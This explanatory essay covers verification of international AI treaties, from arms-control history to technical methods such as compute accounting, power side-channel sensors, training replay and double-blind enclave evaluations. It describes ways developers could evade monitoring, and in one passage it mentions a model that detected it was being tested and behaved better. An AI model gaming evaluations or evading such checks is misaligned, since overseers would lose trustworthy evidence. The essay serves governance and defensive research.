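States can avoid exposing secrets to inspectors if they can see enough from outside. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one.

Air and land forces were different, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as Allied officials had done in defeated Germany. But British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how little war material Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The powers did not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. A country whose AI is weaker than its rivals believe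 might object to inspectors for the same reason.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, is Coe and Vaynman's main example of a trade-off that negotiators eased. The missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. In later talks, the United States proposed continuous access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

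Better design was only part of the explanation. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military strength. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, and a less reform-minded leader might have rejected the same sensor. The case shows that clever inspection rules can make a deal possible once leaders want one, but not that the rules would have been enough on their own.

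### Technologies with both civil and military uses

The airliner factories are an early example of dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications. Almost every technology is dual-use, so Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* focuses on two ways these technologies differ. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civil use. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is widely used, a close look at one use exposes many others.

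Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave them 29 cases. Their argument implies four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and spacecraft: no agreements |

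They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s fell into it. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. To tell whether a spacecraft was meant for repair or sabotage, inspectors would have had to examine craft that held some of each side's most sensitive secrets.

The researchers judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory, but they also classified the technologies themselves, which weakens this evidence. They give modern biological and chemical technology identical scores. For both, military use is hard to recognise, armed forces have few uses for the technology, and the civilian economy has many. Yet they place biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases where inspection is possible. The scores alone can't explain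 why only chemical technology got a treaty with inspections.

### Where AI falls

AI is not among the 24 technologies because the study excluded those that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still predict in their conclusion that AI will fall into the dead zone, because military AI will look like civilian AI unless inspectors examine its inner workings, and because armies and companies will use it for almost everything. They suggest that states might do better to agree on how they behave than on which capabilities they possess. Other countries can observe an attack more easily than they can inspect code, although the attack will already have done damage by then.

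The prediction is about controls on military uses of AI, which would require inspectors to tell an army's model from a bank's. Under a treaty that limited all large training runs, inspectors would instead have to tell a large run from a small one, or from a data centre answering users' questions, which is a narrower problem but still a hard one.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres but probably could after about five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers can spread training across many small sites and that governments use AI for secret work. They are less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, for which they expect verification to remain limited even after those five years. Their forecast for data centres depends on equipment that governments have yet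 to install and test against a determined cheat.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led that study, points out that a person standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Until such equipment exists, an ordinary visit to a data centre would keep the host's models safe but prove very little about them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity before they could detect a forbidden training run. They also consider inspecting AI developers directly, by interviewing staff, auditing documents and perhaps reviewing code. This would reveal far more about compliance, but it would also expose nearly everything a competitor would want to steal.

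How much a visit exposes also depends on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs. A commercial data centre in Texas would be easier to open to inspectors than a military laboratory in the United States or China. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, but separating them gets harder as armed forces rent more computing power from commercial providers.

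### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. UNSCOM had the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but it relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment.

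Some UNSCOM inspectors eavesdropped to find weapons. One of them, Scott Ritter, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. According to TIME, his colleagues carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. Many people would defend this because those units were hiding evidence from the inspectors.

In a separate operation unrelated to UNSCOM's task, American intelligence services used the inspection teams as cover to listen to the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge, Gellman (1999) reported. The American technicians who installed the commission's equipment hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

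American officials admitted only part of this. In January 1999 they described the intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein, as Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported. After Gellman's article appeared in March, a White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to support the inspectors, but he would not comment on whether it had kept them in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

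UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and it never returned. Arms Control Today said the reports of spying might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

The most damaging effect was on how each side interpreted the other's actions. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, mainly of Saddam's palaces and the security service that guarded him. That service had also been in charge of hiding the weapons, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was supporting plots against Saddam, which gave him good reason to keep inspectors out. Most American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

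Coe and Vaynman overstate the importance of this trade-off when they conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without it. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with wider access and found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded less than four months later. With more time, inspectors might have settled whether Iraq had any, but a government that has decided to attack may not want their findings.

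### Why chemical plants have inspectors and biological laboratories do not

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites, accept some random visits, and allow investigations when another member suspected cheating.

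The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not help anyone catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In terms of the example above, he thought *m* would be too low and the leakage too high. Both concerns had some basis. A tank that grows a vaccine can later grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence in hours. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe and the recipe for growing it, which a skilled visitor might recognise.

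However, the draft let hosts restrict what visitors saw, and many American allies considered that protection adequate. The Bush administration cited trade secrets among its reasons for rejecting the protocol, but it might have rejected it anyway, since it also turned against several other international agreements that year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, faced a similar problem, because chemical companies also have secrets and many ordinary chemicals can help to make weapons. Its answer was managed access. When one member demands an inspection of a suspicious site in another, the host cannot simply refuse. But it may:

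- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- restrict chemical tests to whether banned or controlled substances are present;
- have inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of entering them all.

If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is not evidence of a violation. The inspectors' instruments can also run in a mode that reports only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, so a company can show that it isn't making nerve gas without revealing its actual products.

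The American chemical industry supported the treaty, and inspectors have since visited thousands of civilian plants worldwide. In 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed. But managed access has never faced its hardest test, a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, because no member has ever demanded one. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Even then, no member demanded a surprise inspection. The United States has also weakened the procedure through a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

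Chemical weapons were easier for negotiators to deal with than biological weapons, because an army needs tonnes of most chemical weapons and production leaves traces that an instrument can compare with a list. A few living cells can grow into a biological arsenal, and researchers may need the same cells to develop a vaccine. This difference probably explains the outcomes of the negotiations better than Vaynman and Volpe's scores do. AI could pose a similar problem to biological weapons, because model weights are as easy to copy as a microbe, although training the model still takes a great many chips.

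### Nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by weighing and sampling it, fitting seals and installing cameras. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack a country that was visibly not building a bomb. Inspecting the reactors revealed little about the German armed forces.

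The inspections had a large gap: in practice, inspectors visited only the places that a government had declared. Before 1991, Iraq worked secretly on weapons at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors regularly checked its declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. It gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear industry and access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. They can also take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The host country can use "managed access", which limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb.

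Inspecting military sites remains difficult. Coe and Vaynman write that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that regular access to those bases might have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused any deal that required such access.

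The concern that inspections could reveal targets became less theoretical in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that inspectors had monitored for years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The main sites were already well known, so the attackers had little need for information from inspections to find them. But the next government that considers admitting inspectors will remember that doing so did not protect Iran's sites from attack.

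### Counting warheads under New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose but could keep the warheads covered, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host said one of the objects inside was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

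Inspections under the New START treaty worked more than 300 times between the United States and Russia, even though the two countries were aiming the inspected missiles at each other. The pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect the same bases. The treaty expired in February 2026.

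The covers still worked, but what inspectors could learn had become more sensitive. The condition of a bomber base, a minor secret in peacetime, becomes a serious one when somebody is attacking the base. In the worked example, this is like the leakage rising from 10*m*² back to 20*m*², which makes a workable deal impossible even though the inspection rules haven't changed. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same danger in a crisis over Taiwan.

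### What separated success from failure

Inspections have worked best when inspectors had to answer a narrow, physical question, such as how many objects were under the covers or whether a sample contained a listed chemical. The host could then hide everything else. In Iraq, inspectors had to determine whether a hostile government was concealing anything anywhere, which no cover or blinded instrument could have settled. Counting the chips in a commercial data centre resembles a New START inspection, but establishing that no laboratory in a country has discovered a more efficient way to train models would be more like the search in Iraq.

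It also mattered who received the information. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but one of its members turned its equipment into listening posts. An AI inspectorate would face the same risk, because the country with the most experts to lend would be one of the countries under inspection. Technical methods that keep secrets from the inspectors would reduce the need to trust them.

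Still, the successful agreements may have worked more because the stakes were modest than because they were well designed. Most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons before they accepted inspectors, and a few hidden warheads would have changed little between countries that each had over a thousand. The temptation to cheat could be much greater in a race for AI. If the gain from cheating in the worked example rises from 4 to 8, the minimum level of monitoring rises from 0.40 to 0.80, but the host could accept no more than 0.55 even if leakage were halved.

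A treaty's terms can lower that temptation. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one secret bomb matters far less to a country whose rival has a hundred. By the same reasoning, a cap somewhat above today's largest training runs would need less intrusive monitoring than MIRI's much lower one, since a cheat would gain a slightly better model rather than the only powerful one. This reasoning fails if a slightly larger run could produce superintelligence, which is what MIRI fears.

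## How AI rules could be checked without revealing models or data

Under New START, inspectors counted warheads through covers that hid their design. Engineers are trying to build an equivalent for AI that would let a rival government check whether a developer had followed a rule without seeing the developer's model, code or data. No treaty relies on such a system yet, but researchers tested several of its parts in 2025 and 2026.

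Suppose states agree that anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must put it through a common test before using it, such as a test of how much it helps people make biological weapons. Baker and colleagues divide checking such a rule into two tasks. One is to confirm that developers' declarations are true and that the declared models comply. The other is to confirm that nobody has done large-scale work without declaring it, since a developer could test one model honestly while training another in secret.

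A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as in earlier examples, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. To apply the rule there, inspectors would need to count the chips, find out what they computed, confirm that the declared code and data produced the declared model, and then test that model and report the result.

### Counting the chips

Counting AI chips needs little new technology. Visits and cameras would be enough, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two MIRI researchers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. If a host objects to visitors, an auditor could direct a live video tour instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such tours as less invasive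 than visits but less established.

The inspectors would learn the site's computing capacity, but not what it computes. They would also see the building, which cryptography cannot hide.

Inspectors can use the chip count to calculate how much computing an operator could have done. In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million of them, or 8 per cent. If the operator can account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours, too few remain for a secret run of that size. Researchers call this compute accounting. If the chips could run twice as fast as the inspectors assumed, a secret run would need only 4 per cent of the total, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent to rule one out. A developer might also spread a run over several sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

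### Finding out what the chips computed

An operator can account for its chip-hours by logging every job, but inspectors need some reason to believe the log. Most proposals start with hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file with the same string. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash of a record, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keep the record itself. If inspectors later ask for the record, they can recompute the hash to see whether anyone has altered it.

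A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but the record could have been false from the start. Inspectors therefore also want evidence from a source the operator doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device would hash everything that passed through and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive optical splitter would give the operator a copy of the device's outgoing signal, so the operator could recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was leaving. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to submit the original data for checking in a sealed room.

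The inspectors would learn roughly how busy the site was, but not what any customer had asked. However, the operator would have to store the original data, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement required. This arrangement would protect customers from foreign inspectors but create an archive that thieves or the customers' own governments might want to read. A treaty would need to limit how long companies kept the archive and who could open it.

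The device also covers only the outer cables, so it would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building but would not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps on the cables between chips would give more direct evidence. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, lists unsolved problems with splitting those signals and making enough of the equipment, and recommends starting with a site that only runs finished models.

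*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours another method for such sites, partly because it needs no access to code. Inspectors would limit how much data could pass between groups of chips, and would see the wiring but not the data passing through it. During training, chips continually exchange updates to the whole model, which for a model with a trillion weights could mean about two trillion bytes at a time, while a written answer to a user might take a few thousand. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the rest of the building could therefore answer questions efficiently but contribute little to a large training run. MIRI's draft treaty includes such limits among its methods.

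### Sensors outside the chip

A chip's own software can report its power draw, but an operator who controls the software could forge the figures. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and measured the changing current. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models, did unrelated computing or sat idle. Their software used only the current to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights.

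They then tried four ways of disguising training. Software with no previous exposure to the disguise being tested still detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until an extra rule raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The monitoring software learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method depends on complete and honestly made recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings are faulty, the software could miss every hidden episode without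 any sign of trouble. Inspectors could test it with training they had arranged themselves, although this would not reveal every fault.

Both studies monitored a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, so neither shows that the method works across a data centre. At a site with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 across the site every hour. Inspectors could probably dismiss most of them, because a run above the threshold would keep thousands of chips training for weeks or months, but researchers still have to show that such filtering works.

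The probe reveals when a chip is training, answering users or idle, and is meant to reveal nothing else. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Because the raw recordings could expose the same information, a careful host would let only the alarms leave the building.

### Confirming how the developer made the model

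Knowing that a site trained something does not show which model came out. A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution that all three main reports on verification draw on, which is to repeat small, random parts of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, together with the code, data and random numbers used in between. Inspectors receive a hash of each record.
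2. Once the developer has committed to these records, the inspectors choose some segments at random.
3. A trusted computer loads the weights from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so the records form a chain from the untrained network to the finished model. The last hash in the chain identifies the model that must be tested.

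Random choice lets inspectors check a small part of the work. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

If 1 per cent of segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The total number of segments barely matters as long as it is much larger than 300.

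| Share of segments that are false | 60 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

The same formula applies to a data centre's records of all its work, and lower compute limits require far more checks. At the imaginary site, hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would mean falsifying about 8 per cent of a year's records, so 60 checks would be enough. Hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, would mean falsifying only 0.08 per cent, and inspectors would need about 3,800 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

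Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that sampling favours the inspectors. A state that cheats while trying to look compliant must avoid detection every time and may lose everything at the first failure, whereas an open attacker can keep trying. Inspectors can also combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

These figures assume that a check always recognises a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the 95 per cent in the example would fall to 78. Two honest runs may also not match exactly, because chips round numbers off and may add them in a different order, so inspectors have to allow small differences. If hardware faults still made one honest segment in a hundred fail, 300 checks would produce about three failures, as many as if the developer had falsified 1 per cent of segments. Cankaya therefore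 wants states to agree in advance on how to investigate whether a mismatch was caused by malice or technical error. Otherwise a cheat could blame the equipment, or a rival could treat a fault as a violation.

Repeating segments can also take a long time. If the developer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would mean redoing 3 per cent of the computation, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips about 87 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would reduce this to about nine days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many copies of a very large file. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still need better ways to detect records designed to deceive this kind of check.

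### A room that neither side has to trust

The computer that repeats the training has to handle the developer's weights, code and data, so its location matters as much as its accuracy. The developer's government will worry that the machine leaks secrets, and the inspectors will worry that somebody has rigged it to report a match. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data centre", which both sides would inspect as it was built and equipped. Inspectors would learn only whether the segments matched and how much computation they contained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

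The chips are the hardest part to trust. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that everyone can inspect a program down to the last byte, unlike a human inspector. This is an advantage, given that UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq was used for spying. But a program runs on a chip with billions of parts too small to see, and the chip's designer or manufacturer could have tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single way of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

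Cankaya proposes having several independent machines repeat the important calculations, so that no side relies on a chip from its rival. Fast commercial chips would repeat the training, and much simpler devices would compute the hashes, compare results and control what leaves the room. The machines would have no connection to the outside world, and confidential data would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

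This arrangement still needs people on the premises. Guards or cameras would watch who entered, inspectors would examine some of the equipment at random, and sensors would listen for hidden radio or sound signals. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 per cent of that of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. These are targets from a working draft, and nobody has measured the cost on a finished system.

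### Running the test

Researchers have made the most practical progress on testing. An evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train the model to answer them, while the developer wants to protect the model's weights. Confidential computing lets each side send its secret to a protected area of a chip, called an enclave.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a secure enclave works. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes all the software loaded into it and signs the result. Each side compares that hash with the one it expects from the published source code, and sends its data only if they match. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read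 it.

A developer may also want to hide part of the code that runs its model. The system can accept hidden sections if they use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying numbers, which can't send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then trust that the hidden code won't leak the questions, even without knowing what the code calculates.

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran an early pilot with little worth protecting, using GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows from a biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that involved real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini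 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, which develops AI tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model for harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tests ran in a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

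The trial shows that a large company will accept such a test, at least for one of its smaller models, but not that a rival government would. Trask and colleagues reason that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. Google provided both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that it would not collude with the manufacturers. Such trust is reasonable for companies that want to keep doing business with one another, but Chinese officials would hardly rely on American companies to resist the US government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

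Model size is another obstacle. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three safety tests on a model with 8 billion weights in an enclave that used ordinary processors rather than AI chips. They had to compress the model to fit it in, and it scored 51 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent uncompressed. Their measurements also imply that processing the same amount of text cost about 48 times as much as on an AI chip without an enclave. They expect that suitable AI chips could reduce this to about five times, but noted that the protection did not at the time extend across several such chips, which the largest models need. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing on an H100 at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 article rather than from their trial.

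The Cambridge prototype publishes a signed record that links the test result to a hash of the model, so a user can later check that the model answering a question is the one that passed. To enforce the imaginary rule on large training runs, inspectors would compare that hash with the last one in the chain of training records. If a developer trained one model, tested another and released a third, these checks would show a mismatch.

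### Reporting only pass or fail

The enclave could report to inspectors only whether the model had passed, keeping its score, answers, weights and training data hidden. But inspectors could work out the score if they were able to repeat the test with a different pass mark each time. Seven pass-or-fail results would be enough to locate a score between 0 and 100 to within about one point. The agreement should therefore fix the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance.

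But a short answer can hide a flawed test. Astra's testers could tell that the model often detected that it was being tested because they saw more than a score. An inspector who received only the word "pass" might never know that the model had behaved better than usual during the test. A better system would let trusted evaluators examine the answers inside the sealed room and report "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, though each person admitted would be another possible source of leaks.

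Cryptography cannot improve the test itself. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of its longer report, concludes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Even if the whole verification chain worked perfectly, it might prove only that a dangerous model had passed an inadequate test.

### What people could reveal

These devices work only at sites that inspectors know about. To find an undeclared data centre, or a secret project inside a declared one, states would also rely on people. Three of the six methods in Baker and colleagues' report do this: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. The other three are security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between the chips, and external sensors.

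The sampling formula roughly shows why whistleblowers could be effective. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that at least one would do so. In reality these chances are not independent. A government would choose loyal staff, tell as few people as possible and threaten anyone who talked. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how effective whistleblowing and interviews would be, although they rate both as relatively simple and say there is good precedent for them.

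These methods are also worse at protecting secrets. An engineer who reports a violation may have to explain how the model works, whereas a hash reveals nothing about a file. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential programmes with a narrow scope, so that staff could report a forbidden training run without disclosing everything they know. The researchers also say better lie detectors might help with interviews, but warn that governments could abuse them. An agreement could reasonably protect people who speak voluntarily without allowing foreign officials to use lie detectors on anyone.

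### How ready the methods are

The three main reports agree that states could eventually check whether rules on large data centres are being followed, and that most of the equipment needed is not ready. They make different assumptions about the task. Baker and colleagues, who leave out small projects, think each of their six methods could eventually provide enough evidence on its own. They also think states could probably get around the devices until research makes substantial progress.

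Combining methods may catch fewer violations than it appears to. If six methods each caught half of all violations and failed independently, together they would catch 98 per cent. But taps and sensors would both depend on trusted computers to analyse their recordings, so one flaw in those computers could defeat both.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. It concludes that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research. One exception might be a secure processor attached to existing chips, which could compare a chip's memory with the declared work. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years. The MIRI researchers consider it especially difficult to prove that known chips have not taken part in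 a large training run and to monitor every copy of a model in use.

Harack and colleagues make the most pessimistic technical assumptions, including that AI methods improve quickly. Their five-year forecast for data centres is one of several estimates:

| Type of agreement | Could states check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
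| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons come last because they move around and contain military secrets, so inspectors cannot watch them continuously or examine them closely. The rule on large training runs is a data-centre agreement, the only type in the table that changes from "no" to "yes".

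The three reports' judgements may be sound, but the field is small and they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage helped write both Baker and colleagues' report and the Oxford report, as well as the account of the Gemini trial. Aaron Scher of MIRI also contributed to the Oxford report.

Engineers have begun to connect the separate parts. Amodo, a hardware company that also hosted the chips in both sensor studies, is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and repeats some of the rack's work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the project but gives no results. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises an Amodo progress report, which found that the algorithms had advanced well. The report rated server security, tap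 installation, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Nobody had begun systematically trying to defeat the method of repeating work. Both companies hope to supply this equipment, so their admission of slow progress is more credible than a claim of success would be.

Governments that want an agreement sooner can accept more intrusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that greater access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A treaty could therefore be much less intrusive in five years than next year, but only if governments pay for that technology and let hostile experts try to break it before it is needed.

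## Whether monitoring could stay limited to large data centres

The inspection devices under development would be used in data centres, so private computers would not be monitored as long as dangerous models could come only from large sites. Supporters of limits say that a few hundred sites worldwide are big enough to matter. Critics expect inspectors to move towards monitoring smaller machines as training requires less compute. Whether they are right depends largely on how fast training methods improve.

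### How small a site could matter

Cooling equipment largely determines whether an outsider can find a hidden data centre, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. For each size of site, the table gives their description and the largest training run the site could complete in 90 days, assuming the same chip speed as earlier examples.

| Chips (H100s) | Power | Largest 90-day run | What an observer would see |
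|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts (MW) in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

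The supporters' claim that monitoring could stay limited to a few hundred sites holds if the threshold is high. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. That estimate dates from 2023 and is probably too low, but inspectors could still manage a list of that length. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with about 320 chips could break the rules, and the same researchers put the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Other draft agreements would ban runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, so the claim's accuracy depends on the proposal.

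A developer could also link several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training spread across several clusters from training on computers that volunteers contribute. If developers linked clusters, inspectors would have to consider medium-sized data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 chips split among 20 sites, and argues that a state could easily afford this even if training cost 30 per cent more. In a simulation summarised by MIRI, clusters too small to trigger monitoring could together exceed every existing or proposed threshold, at a cost a determined developer could afford.

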